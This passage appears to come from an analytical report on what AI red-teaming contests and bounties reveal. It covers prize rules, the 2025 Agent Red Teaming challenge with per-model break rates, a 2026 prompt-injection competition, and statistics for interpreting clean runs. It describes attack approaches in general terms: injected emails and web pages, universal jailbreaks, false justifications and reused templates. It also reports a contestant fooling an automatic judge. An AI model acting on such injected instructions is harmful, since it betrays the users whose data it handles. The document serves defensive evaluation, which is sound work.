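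Schneier allowed a few exceptions. In the RSA challenges, people factored large numbers or searched for keys by brute force. He considered these challenges fair because researchers were already interested in those problems and the prizes only drew attention to them. He also approved of his own company's contest for Twofish, its candidate for a new encryption standard, which offered $10,000 for the best criticism of the cipher. He had an obvious interest in calling that contest fair, but his reasons are good. The company had published the cipher in full and hadn't defined in advance what a winning attack looked like.

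He wrote that "the true measure of trustworthiness is how much analysis has been done," and he thought contests were a poor way to get that analysis. But if organisers measured the analysis done during a contest, the result could count as evidence by his standard.

The complaint about unfair rules applies less to some recent contests. Swiss Post published its source code, and in the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. But they couldn't see the full definitions of the agent's tools, and they attacked through a web page. These limits ruled out attacks computed directly from a model's weights, much as the FEAL contest ruled out the attacks that later broke the cipher.

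### What each payment rule rewards

Participants respond to whatever the organisers pay for. The main rules lead to quite different searches.

| Organisers pay for | What participants gain by doing | What they have little reason to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The first break of a target | Working fast, starting with attacks they know | A second, different way to break the same target |
| The number of breaks | Reusing one cheap attack on many targets | Failures that take days to find |
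| Breaks that few others achieve | Moving to the hardest targets | Failures that many people can find |
| Severity | Aiming for the worst outcome | Minor faults that could combine into a serious one |
| The best report | Showing a pattern and explaining it | Isolated failures |
| Time worked, whatever the result | Examining what the owner asked for | Anything outside the contract |

Organisers often combine several rules. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) explains how the company divided $10,000 in prize money in the first phase of its email contest. Each combination of setting, defence and model was a separate level, and teams tried to solve as many as possible. They earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The bonus for rarely solved levels partly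 corrects a weakness of paying by the number of levels solved, which is that a hard level earns no more than an easy one. It also makes a team's reward depend on which levels other teams solve, which the team can't know when it chooses a level.

Paying more for later stages can have a similar effect, because it gives skilled participants a reason to stay after the easier tasks are done. CrowdStrike, a security company, divided the $100,000 for its contest of August and September 2026 into $10,000 for the first act, $20,000 for the second and $70,000 for the third.

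A severity rule concentrates effort on the outcomes the owner fears most. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak, for example, encourages people to look for one prompt that works everywhere instead of collecting narrow ones. But someone has to grade severity, and participants will argue for a higher grade. Paying for the best report, as the Twofish contest did, avoids a fixed definition of success, but the organisers then need experts to read and compare the reports.

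Any prize rule also rewards participants for fooling the judge. In the 2025 contest that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes, one task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. A participant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, which satisfied the automatic judge. The paper lists this among several false positives that met the literal wording of a target but not its intent.

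### Bug bounties and paid examinations

A bug bounty is an offer, usually with no closing date, to pay outsiders for finding flaws. As Schneier argued in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005), bounties are a reasonable addition to a software security programme but no substitute for hiring analysts and testers.

Readers who commented on his post disagreed about whom a bounty attracts. Jeremy Bowers, a self-described experienced developer who likes finding security holes, wrote that even a guaranteed $100 per bug wouldn't tempt him, because he couldn't predict what he would find or what the company would accept. He expected such schemes to attract mainly students with time to spare. Jeff Olhoeft thought the main benefit was getting customers who had already run into a bug to report it properly. These are only opinions, but they describe two different sources of reports. If Olhoeft is right,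 a bounty mostly collects what people notice in ordinary use, and a year with few reports is weak evidence about what a determined attacker would find.

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. As people report the easy flaws, the rest tend to take longer to find, so the expected pay per hour falls unless the owner raises the rewards or changes the system. Skilled people may then leave for a newer programme. A fall in reports could mean that few flaws remain or that few people are still looking, and the owner can't tell which from the reports alone. Newcomers can help, because someone with different tools may quickly find what the regulars have missed.

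Guaranteed pay lets a system's owner know how much effort went into a search, even if it finds little. The Swiss Chancellery, for example, commissioned 15 working days of examination from Orange Cyberdefense. The owner can also direct paid staff to tedious work that few would do for a prize, such as installing the entire system. But a small team has its own habits and blind spots, and an engineer on a daily rate may earn nothing extra for finding a serious flaw. An owner who wants both breadth and known effort probably has to fund both prizes and a paid team.

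### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming challenge from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, as main sponsor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 language models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had simulated tools and a specific forbidden outcome, such as disclosing a patient's records, pursuing a goal against explicit rules, producing prohibited content or taking a prohibited action.

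The scenarios were released in four waves. On the contest page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, Gray Swan promised new behaviours and more prize money each week, which gave participants a reason to return and kept some money for late starters. According to Gray Swan (2025), there were prizes for overall performance, large numbers of breaks, being first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, and newcomers who broke a model. Gray Swan also paid participants for reporting harmless requests that a model refused, so a model couldn't look perfect by refusing everything.

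During the contest, participants saw the models only under code names, mostly taken from stars. Gray Swan later identified 15 of the models and kept seven anonymous at the request of their developers.

| Code name | Model | Attempts | Breaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Aldebaran | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
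| Vulpecula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| Achernar | GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| Algol | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2,259 | 2.44% |
| Draco | o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Canopus | o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| Vega | GPT-4.5 preview | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| Spica | Not disclosed | 105,618 | 3,160 | 2.99% |
| Arcturus | Not disclosed | 102,442 | 3,468 | 3.39% |
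| Procyon | Command R | 103,121 | 3,833 | 3.72% |
| Pollux | Not disclosed | 81,544 | 3,087 | 3.79% |
| Andromeda | Not disclosed | 80,166 | 3,252 | 4.06% |
| Castor | Not disclosed | 82,611 | 3,378 | 4.09% |
| Deneb | Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| Regulus | o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| Fomalhaut | Not disclosed | 78,117 | 3,440 | 4.40% |
| Orion | Not disclosed | 35,350 | 1,640 | 4.64% |
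| Betelgeuse | o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Altair | Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Antares | Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Capella | Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

These rates amount to about 68 attempts per break for the most robust model and 15 for the least robust. Every model failed at least once in every scenario, so the ranking shows how hard each model was to break and doesn't separate safe models from unsafe ones.

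Participants made an average of about 107,000 attempts on each of the four most robust models and about 66,000 on each of the three least robust. A prize for breaking each model once in each scenario could produce this pattern, because people stop sooner when a model is quick to break. The number of attempts on a model therefore depends partly on its robustness, and a large number doesn't necessarily mean that participants were especially interested in it.

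Gray Swan added o3 near the end, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the late start may have inflated o3's rate. By then participants had presumably worked out attacks on the other models and could try them on o3 immediately. The paper also reports average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks in conversation and 27.1% for indirect attacks placed in material the agent reads. Its combined average is 12.7%, but the totals in the table give about 3.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is probably still informative, but those percentages shouldn't be compared with the rates for individual models.

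The top five participants each had 924 unique breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 × 21, they had probably broken every scenario on every model that counted towards the ranking, which perhaps excluded one of the models added late. If so, 924 was the maximum, and a participant who had reached it could gain nothing in the ranking by finding a second way to break a model, even though a company repairing its agent would want to know about both.

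### The prompt-injection competition

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 was smaller and narrower. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000. They attacked 13 models, but only through material that the agents read while working. A pilot wave with four scenarios preceded two main waves with 37 in total. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 coding agents and eight agents that operate a screen.

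In the 2025 table, each model has a single code name. If all participants saw the same names, they could have told one another which models were easy to break. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different random set of names and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The first model listed, which was also the default choice, therefore varied randomly across participants.

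The success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Among types of agent, it was highest for those with specialised tools (4.82%), followed by those that operate a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues had asked companies to switch off any extra filters they normally run around their models, so the rates apply to the models alone and may be higher than those for the products people use.

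In the two main waves, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario, but this average doesn't show how they divided those attempts. One of the 24 unbroken scenarios might have withstood 2,000 careful attempts and another only 20 casual ones, and both would still be counted as unbroken.

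The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's series in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that companies put around a model. Results on that software would be more useful for an assurance case than results on the model alone. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces a $300,000 challenge on October 20, 2026, with a redesigned platform intended for people of all backgrounds. Newcomers will increase the number of participants but may not increase the skill applied to the hardest targets.

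### What the money bought

Both contests had roughly $86 in prize money per participant ($171,800 among almost 2,000 people and $40,000 among 464). At Schneier's 1998 rate, that buys about 41 minutes of a competent cryptanalyst's time. Participants in the 2025 challenge averaged about 900 attempts each, so most of them can't have been working for a normal wage.

The money was also unevenly shared. Gray Swan paid 161 people in 2025, about one in twelve participants. The top ten in the overall ranking received about $53,700 in total, or 31% of the money. Only $10,000 of that was for their places in the ranking, and the person in fourth place earned the most, $9,262. Gray Swan also offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which some of them may have valued more than the prize money.

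Schneier's prediction that competent people wouldn't bother therefore seems wrong for these contests. One likely reason is that starting took little effort. A cryptanalyst in 1998 might have had to reverse-engineer a product before attacking it, whereas a Gray Swan participant could type an attack into a web page and see the response at once. This advantage shrinks as models become more robust. At a success rate of 0.5%, a participant needs about 200 attempts per break, compared with about 12 at 8.5%. If the prize per break is the same, participants earn far less for the same effort on the harder model, and Schneier's argument starts to apply again.

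### A few people do most of the searching

In the prompt-injection competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for the others. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of the size of the search.

Individual contributions could matter even more than this suggests. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that had almost identical wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had worked on something else, the contest might not have revealed the weakness these attacks exploited.

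Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models reflect the models themselves, not uneven attention from attackers. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. This reasonably supports the ranking, particularly where the gaps are large, such as 8.5% versus 0.5%. But the number of attackers doesn't show how much skilled work each model received, because someone who made three attempts counts the same as someone who made 3,000.

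Another contest shows how a result can depend on who enters. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, with 11 tasks that involved making AI systems misbehave. Of the 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all of them. The last task, which required several steps, was solved by 74 players.

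Of the 170 players who tried the last task, 74 solved it. All 124 players who solved at least ten tasks tried it, and 73 succeeded. Of the other 93 players, 46 tried it and one succeeded. If only this weaker group had entered, without that one player, the organisers could truthfully have announced that 45 people had attacked the system and none had succeeded.

CAISI, a US government centre, helped analyse the prompt-injection data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests give a better idea than fixed tests of how defences will hold up against real adversaries, who adapt their attacks to the target. The case for human attackers over a fixed list is convincing, but how well contestants stand in for real adversaries depends on the prize. A criminal who wants one company's confidential mail may spend months on one agent, while a contestant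 paid by the number of breaks would probably move on within the hour.

### What organisers should record about effort

An unsuccessful search counts as evidence only if readers know what the searchers did. Existing contests have recorded some of this, and a few additions to those records would answer most of Schneier's question about the 1,000 hours.

Reported hours of effort should count only time spent attacking. Bozdemir and colleagues found that the median time to a first solution was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but about 19 minutes from when a team first opened a task. Most of the longer figure was time when people were asleep, at work or not yet taking part. Organisers can estimate active time from log timestamps if they include people who gave up and separate human attempts from automated ones.

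Skill is harder to measure, but participants' earlier results give some indication of it. Organisers could report how many participants had previously broken a comparable system and how many hours those people contributed, because the total hours for all participants don't show how much time the experts spent.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to classify the attempts by 27 strategies, and each attempt used four on average. About half of all attempts offered the agent some justification for the harmful action. Only 1,550 of the 271,588 attempts switched languages or used a language other than English, or about three for each pairing of a model with a scenario. The contest therefore provides a lot of evidence about false justifications and very little about attacks in other languages, a difference that the total number of attempts doesn't show.

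Removing duplicates takes more than comparing exact text. Dziemian and colleagues deleted repeated attacks by comparing a digital fingerprint of each one, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so someone who submits the same idea 500 times with small edits still adds 500 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that one person's heavy use of one strategy can distort the figures, but they left those attempts in because they saw no clear way to remove them. Reporting both the raw total and the number of clearly different attacks would at least show the size of the problem.

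Coverage means the number of attempts on each part of the scope, including parts that nobody attempted. In the HackerOne contest, 96 active players opened the last task without solving it and 47 never opened it. Only the 96 who opened it provide any evidence that it was hard.

For the email agent that must not forward confidential messages, a useful record might show that 30 participants spent 900 hours actively attacking version 3, and that 600 of those hours came from eight people who had broken a similar agent before. It might also show that the participants tried 14 kinds of attack, two of them fewer than ten times, using 6,200 clearly different emails, none with attachments, and that the agent forwarded no confidential message. The company could cite this as evidence about attacks in the text of an email. It would also know that it had no evidence about attachments and could pay somebody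 to examine them.

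## What can be inferred from failures found, or from none

The email company's imaginary contest ended with 6,200 clearly different emails and no leak. A simple formula can turn such a result into a failure rate if the tests are random. Attackers' attempts are not random, which is the main reason contests are hard to interpret.

### A clean run of random tests

Suppose the company draws n emails at random from the mail its sales department actually receives, gives each one to a fresh copy of the agent, and finds no leak. Let p be the probability that a random email causes a leak. The probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

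(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean random trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% |

The company therefore needs about 300,000 clean trials to support the claim that fewer than one email in 100,000 causes a leak. The bound is an upper limit on the leak rate, not an estimate of it. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.3% without making the result very surprising. One leak among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%, and if the company then repaired the agent, it would have to start counting trials again.

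The formula holds only if the emails come from the population that the claim is about and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another.

Attackers' emails meet neither condition. Putting 6,200 into the formula gives a bound of 0.05%, but it isn't clear what rate this bounds. The contestants' emails aren't a sample of ordinary mail. The leak rate in ordinary use is often likely to be lower, because the contestants' emails are a harder test, but an ordinary leak can also come from a situation no attacker thought of, such as a user asking the agent to forward a whole thread that happens to contain one confidential message. The emails aren't a sample of future attacks either, since the next attacker may know a technique that none of the contestants used. And the attempts aren't independent, because people read the agent's reply, adjust the wording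 and try again.

A single success rate can describe results poorly, as it does for Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt-injection competition. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, and each scenario received the average of about 320 attempts, each scenario would have about a 20% chance of staying unbroken. We would then expect seven or eight of the 37 scenarios to stay unbroken, but 24 did. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, perhaps because some were much easier or received more attempts, or because one success in a scenario led to others.

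Even if the attempts were independent, 320 without a success would only put an upper bound of 0.9% on a scenario's success rate, which is higher than the model's average. So a typical unbroken scenario hasn't been shown to be safer than average.

### Which attempts count

In that competition, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. The 3.2% figure counts the other 203,954 attempts as failures, although no judge examined them. It is probably close to the truth, because participants had a strong reason to submit anything that looked like a success, but it is too low if they overlooked any.

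The 12.8% partly measures how well participants recognised their own successes. If they had withheld half of the submissions that failed, the figure would have been 22.7%, with no change in the models or the attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each model-scenario pair, and reran them on all the models. This gave each model another success rate, with a very different denominator.

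| What the percentage is a share of | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts on that model | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios, counting any success as a break | 35% | 100% |

The figures in the table are all correct, but they apply to different questions. Someone worried about a single hostile email from an average contestant would look at the first row, and someone who wants to know whether a persistent group can eventually cause a particular kind of harm would look at the last. The choice of figure can also change how the models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate over all attempts, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse in the reruns. The rerun figures also depend on the mix of attacks, since 344 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and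 only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5.

Large denominators also make these rates look more precise than they are. For agents with specialised tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Treating every attempt as independent would give roughly that interval, but most of the attempts came from a few people. Suppose the attempts came in batches of 100 from the same person, with a correlation of 0.05 between attempts in a batch. The variance would then be larger by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or almost six, and the interval would run from about 4.5% to 5.2%. The real batches were often much bigger than 100.

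### One success in many tries

An attacker who wants one confidential message needs only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If a company received one such attack a day, there would be an 84% chance that at least one would succeed within a year. A rate that looks excellent in a ranking can therefore be unacceptable for an agent that reads mail from strangers all day.

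These figures again assume that tries are independent, and if they aren't, the error can go in either direction. Suppose that one scenario in ten has a 5% success rate per try and the other nine can't be broken. The average is still 0.5%, but someone who makes 100 tries at a randomly chosen scenario now has about a 10% chance of success instead of 39%, and 1,000 tries barely improve it. When difficulty varies like this, the formula overstates the chance of breaking a randomly chosen target, as it does in the extreme case of resending an email that can't succeed.

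Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who reads each reply may have a much better chance on the hundredth try than on the first. Attackers can also learn on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If tries are independent, an email with a 44% chance of working has an 82% chance of working at least once in three tries. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, by contrast, never worked on Opus 4.5. A failure found in a robust model is therefore a good reason to check other models for it, but much less can be inferred about stronger models from a failure in a weak one.

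The models' randomness also matters. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken, some failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Some drop is expected because the attacks were selected for having worked once. But because results vary between runs and the competition tried each attack only once per model, it must also have recorded some failures that would have been successes on another run. An email that works half the time has a 94% chance of working at least once in four attempts.

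### Failures seen exactly once

When a search finds failures, the types it found only once help indicate what it missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, whose users chose three-letter groups from a book as part of the key. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that Turing wanted to estimate how likely an unknown group was to be one he had already seen.

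The argument is short. Suppose the company runs n random tests and sorts each result into exactly one type, with "no leak" as a type of its own. Now set one test aside and ask whether its result would have been new, given the other n − 1. It would have been new only if no other test showed the same type, which means that its type appears exactly once in the whole set. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then f₁ of the n tests pass this check. Because the tests are random and their order doesn't matter, the next test should have about the same chance of showing something new:

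Probability that the next test shows a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n tests is the sum over all types of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the probability that the nth test shows a type absent from the previous n − 1. The estimate therefore applies to the nth test rather than the next one, which hardly matters when n is large.

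Suppose 200 random emails cause the email agent to leak ten times. Five leaks happen when the agent forwards a whole thread, three when it summarises an attachment, one when it translates a message and one when it fills in a calendar invitation. Two types appeared only once, so the next email has about a 2/200 = 1% chance of causing a new type of leak. The overall leak rate is about 10/200 = 5%. If the company repaired all four faults without creating others, the rate should fall to about 1%. That estimate is based on only two leaks, though, so a true figure of 3% wouldn't be surprising.

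The Fuzzing Book tests the estimate on a simplified simulation of the Enigma problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 of the three-letter groups had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

The method gives no useful answer for the company's contest, which found no leaks. The number of leak types seen exactly once is therefore zero, so the estimate is also zero, whether the company ran ten tests or ten million.

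### Testing as species discovery

Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that try to crash another program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer often runs for days without causing a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) therefore counts what the program does, not only its failures. It treats a fuzzer's run like a survey of insects in a forest, where each input is a captured insect and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. An input that crashes the program belongs to a different species from one that takes the same path safely.

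If every new kind of crash counts as a new species, the probability of a new kind of crash can't be higher than the probability of a new species, which the Good-Turing formula estimates. That estimate is therefore an estimated upper limit on residual risk, the probability that one more test would reveal a failure after testing has stopped, even if testing found no failures.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and found no crashes. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had occurred exactly once, which lowered the estimate to about 0.8 in a million. A cruder method, which uses the number of inputs since the last new path, gave estimates that jumped by up to four orders of magnitude within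 seconds.

He also estimated how many paths AFL could find if it ran forever. The formula, which ecologists call Chao1, is approximately

Estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of types found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, with 4,944 paths found and 70 of them seen twice, this gives about 6,370. At 24 hours, with about 150 more paths found and 42 seen twice, it gives about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The total was therefore too high after half a day and too low after a full day. The display at 24 hours showed that AFL had covered about 98% of the paths it could reach, but judged by the later estimate it was nearer 94%. Böhme considers the first day a sensible point at which to think about stopping, and it may well have been, but an estimated total can mislead a tester who relies on a single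 reading.

Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, which testers can estimate. He was answering the old objection that testing can show only their presence. His claim is true in a narrow sense. As he acknowledges, the statistics cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can generate from its starting files. They don't cover an input that an attacker writes by some other method, and they depend on a detector that registers the failure. An assurance case could cite the estimate to support the claim that more of the same testing is unlikely to find a crash, which is weaker than the claim that a crash is unlikely in use.

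To apply this to a language model, a company has to define what counts as a species. It could classify its agent's behaviour by the sequence of tools it calls, marking leaks separately. If the categories are so fine that every reply is unique, the estimated chance of something new stays near 100% and supports no claim. If there are only two categories, "leak" and "no leak", the estimate after a clean run is zero again. Useful categories lie somewhere in between, and the company would have to justify its choice without knowing what the undiscovered leaks look like.

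### When the search learns

Many fuzzers, including AFL, keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to produce further inputs. Suppose a crash happens only when a file starts with three particular bytes. A fuzzer that picks all three at random succeeds about once in 16.8 million inputs. If each correct byte makes the program run new code, a fuzzer like AFL can keep that byte and work on the next one. It then needs about 256 tries per byte on average, or fewer than 800 in total, provided it is altering the right position. Once two bytes are correct, the chance that the next input causes the crash is one in 256, up from one in 16.8 million at the start. The Good-Turing formula doesn't account for this increase, because it treats the next test as another draw from the same population.

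In 2018 Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well for AFL even though it learns. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer learns. An engineer who stops once the estimate looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. Böhme and his colleagues proposed two new classes of estimator to correct the bias.

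Human attackers learn from much less information than a fuzzer needs, so there is good reason to expect the same bias in a contest. They also copy attacks that work. When a contestant finds a new type of leak and immediately uses it five more times, that type no longer counts as seen only once. The estimated chance of finding something new therefore falls, although nobody has learned anything about the leaks that remain.

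### Counting tests instead of pieces of code

The estimate can also be far too high. A single input usually runs many pieces of code, so if a tester counts every piece that has run exactly once, one unusual input can add hundreds to the count. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the standard estimate is 0.04. The hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch, and the count rises to 1,021. The estimate is now 10.21, which can't be a probability. It estimates how many new pieces of code the next test will reach, and most of those pieces only ever run together.

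Their correction is to divide the number of tests that ran at least one such piece of code by the total number of tests. In the example, the number of such tests rises from two to three at the hundredth test, and the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

Lee and Böhme compared the two methods on eight real programs, running each 20 times with the fuzzer's learning switched off. To approximate the true answer, they let the fuzzer continue and counted how often it reached new code. The new method had the smaller error on every program. Its error was 2% of the old method's for the database program SQLite and 95% for the image library libpng, with a median of about 20%.

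In practice, the new estimate helps testers decide when to stop. For SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after about 6.4 minutes. A tester would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using the new estimate, but after nearly six hours using the old one.

Both methods greatly overestimate the probability of finding an actual bug. On four programs with known bugs, the old estimate was roughly 125 to 3,600 times too high, and the new one roughly 40 to 350 times too high. By Lee and Böhme's figures, the new estimate was about 3 times closer for one program and 10 to 20 times closer for the others, though they describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude. The remaining gap is not surprising, since most new code doesn't contain a bug.

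In further tests with the fuzzer's learning switched on, one of the 2021 corrections understated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 2,600 on average (on a logarithmic scale). Another overstated it by a factor of about 70, which the new method reduced to about 33. For an assurance case, an estimate 33 times too high is much better than one 2,600 times too low, because it leads to extra testing but doesn't make the system look safer than it is.

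The same idea could help with the copying problem in contests. Organisers could treat each participant as one test and count those who found at least one type of failure that nobody else found. If six of 40 participants found one, the chance that another participant would find something new is about 15%. A contestant's repetitions no longer affect this estimate, but it holds only if the participants worked separately and the next one resembles them in skill and methods.

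### Two teams and the failures they share

The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of how many failures remain unfound. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries a mark.

Suppose two teams examine the email agent independently. One finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found ten of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the failures that exist. Its own 15 should then be about half of the total:

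Estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different failures, which leaves about five undiscovered. The estimated total of 30 is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 37.5 with eight shared failures or 25 with 12.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a failure the first team found than one it missed. If both teams use the same tools or have read the same collection of known attacks, their lists will overlap more than they would if the teams had searched independently. With 14 shared failures, the estimated total is about 21. The teams would have found 21 different failures, so the company would conclude that almost none were left, when the large overlap might only mean that both teams had looked in the same places. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither team's methods could reveal.

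The estimate can be too low even when the teams never communicate and share no tools, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy failures and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 9 + 4 = 13 failures, with 8.1 + 0.4 = 8.5 in common. The formula gives 13 × 13 / 8.5, or about 20, when the true total is 50. The company would expect two or three failures to remain, but there would be more than 30.

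Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one attacks through attachments and the other through message text, they may find only two failures in common, and the estimate rises to 150. A company that uses this method should therefore record how the teams worked, and preferably choose teams with different backgrounds and let both search the whole scope. It also needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same failure. An organiser can also plant known failures in the system and count how many a search misses.

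Shared methods are hard to avoid in open contests. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have arrived at similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques. A small estimate of the failures left unfound in such a contest is therefore best read as a minimum.

### The steady growth of breaks

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The line was approximately straight for every model, robust or weak, so the ten-thousandth attempt was about as likely to succeed as the thousandth.

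The straight line is good evidence that participants were not running out of successful attacks. If they had been, the success rate would have fallen and the line would have flattened. The curves therefore don't support a claim that a model had been searched so thoroughly that few successful attacks remained.

The break counts don't show how many faults the models had, because several breaks can come from the same fault. A copy of an attack with one word changed counted as another break. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, so participants could keep exploiting the same fault. If they did so with a steady success rate, the cumulative count of breaks would rise in a straight line. A model with hundreds of separate faults, discovered one after another, could produce the same line.

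Other features of the contest could have kept the lines straight. The scenarios came out in two main waves, so participants got new targets halfway through. They could also move to another scenario once they had broken one.

The lines also steepen in places, which suggests that a few ideas produced many breaks. Several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, show a steeper section between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered an effective strategy and were reusing it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked across many scenarios. The line for Meta's SecAlign 70B went flat when a technical problem made the model temporarily unavailable. A reader who saw only the curve might have thought the attackers were exhausted.

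The number of failures depends heavily on how a failure is defined. The collected set contained about seven successful attacks for each pairing of a model with a scenario. If that average covers only the pairings that somebody broke, there were about 380 such pairings, compared with 8,648 breaks. Even 380 isn't a count of faults, because one attack template could work in many scenarios and on several models, and one pairing could have several unrelated weaknesses.

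To check whether attackers are running out of new weaknesses to find, organisers would have to group the successful attacks by the weakness they exploit and plot the number of groups against the effort spent. Grouping by wording, as Dziemian and colleagues did, is easier. They found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios, and each of four groups came entirely from one person. By the reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate, so many groups with a single discoverer would suggest that another skilled participant had a good chance of adding a new group. But people tend to reuse their own phrasing, so grouping by wording will separate different people's attacks even when they exploit the same weakness. For a more reliable count, somebody would have to repair one weakness at a time and see which attacks stop working.

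## Planted failures and submitted tools as measures of the searchers

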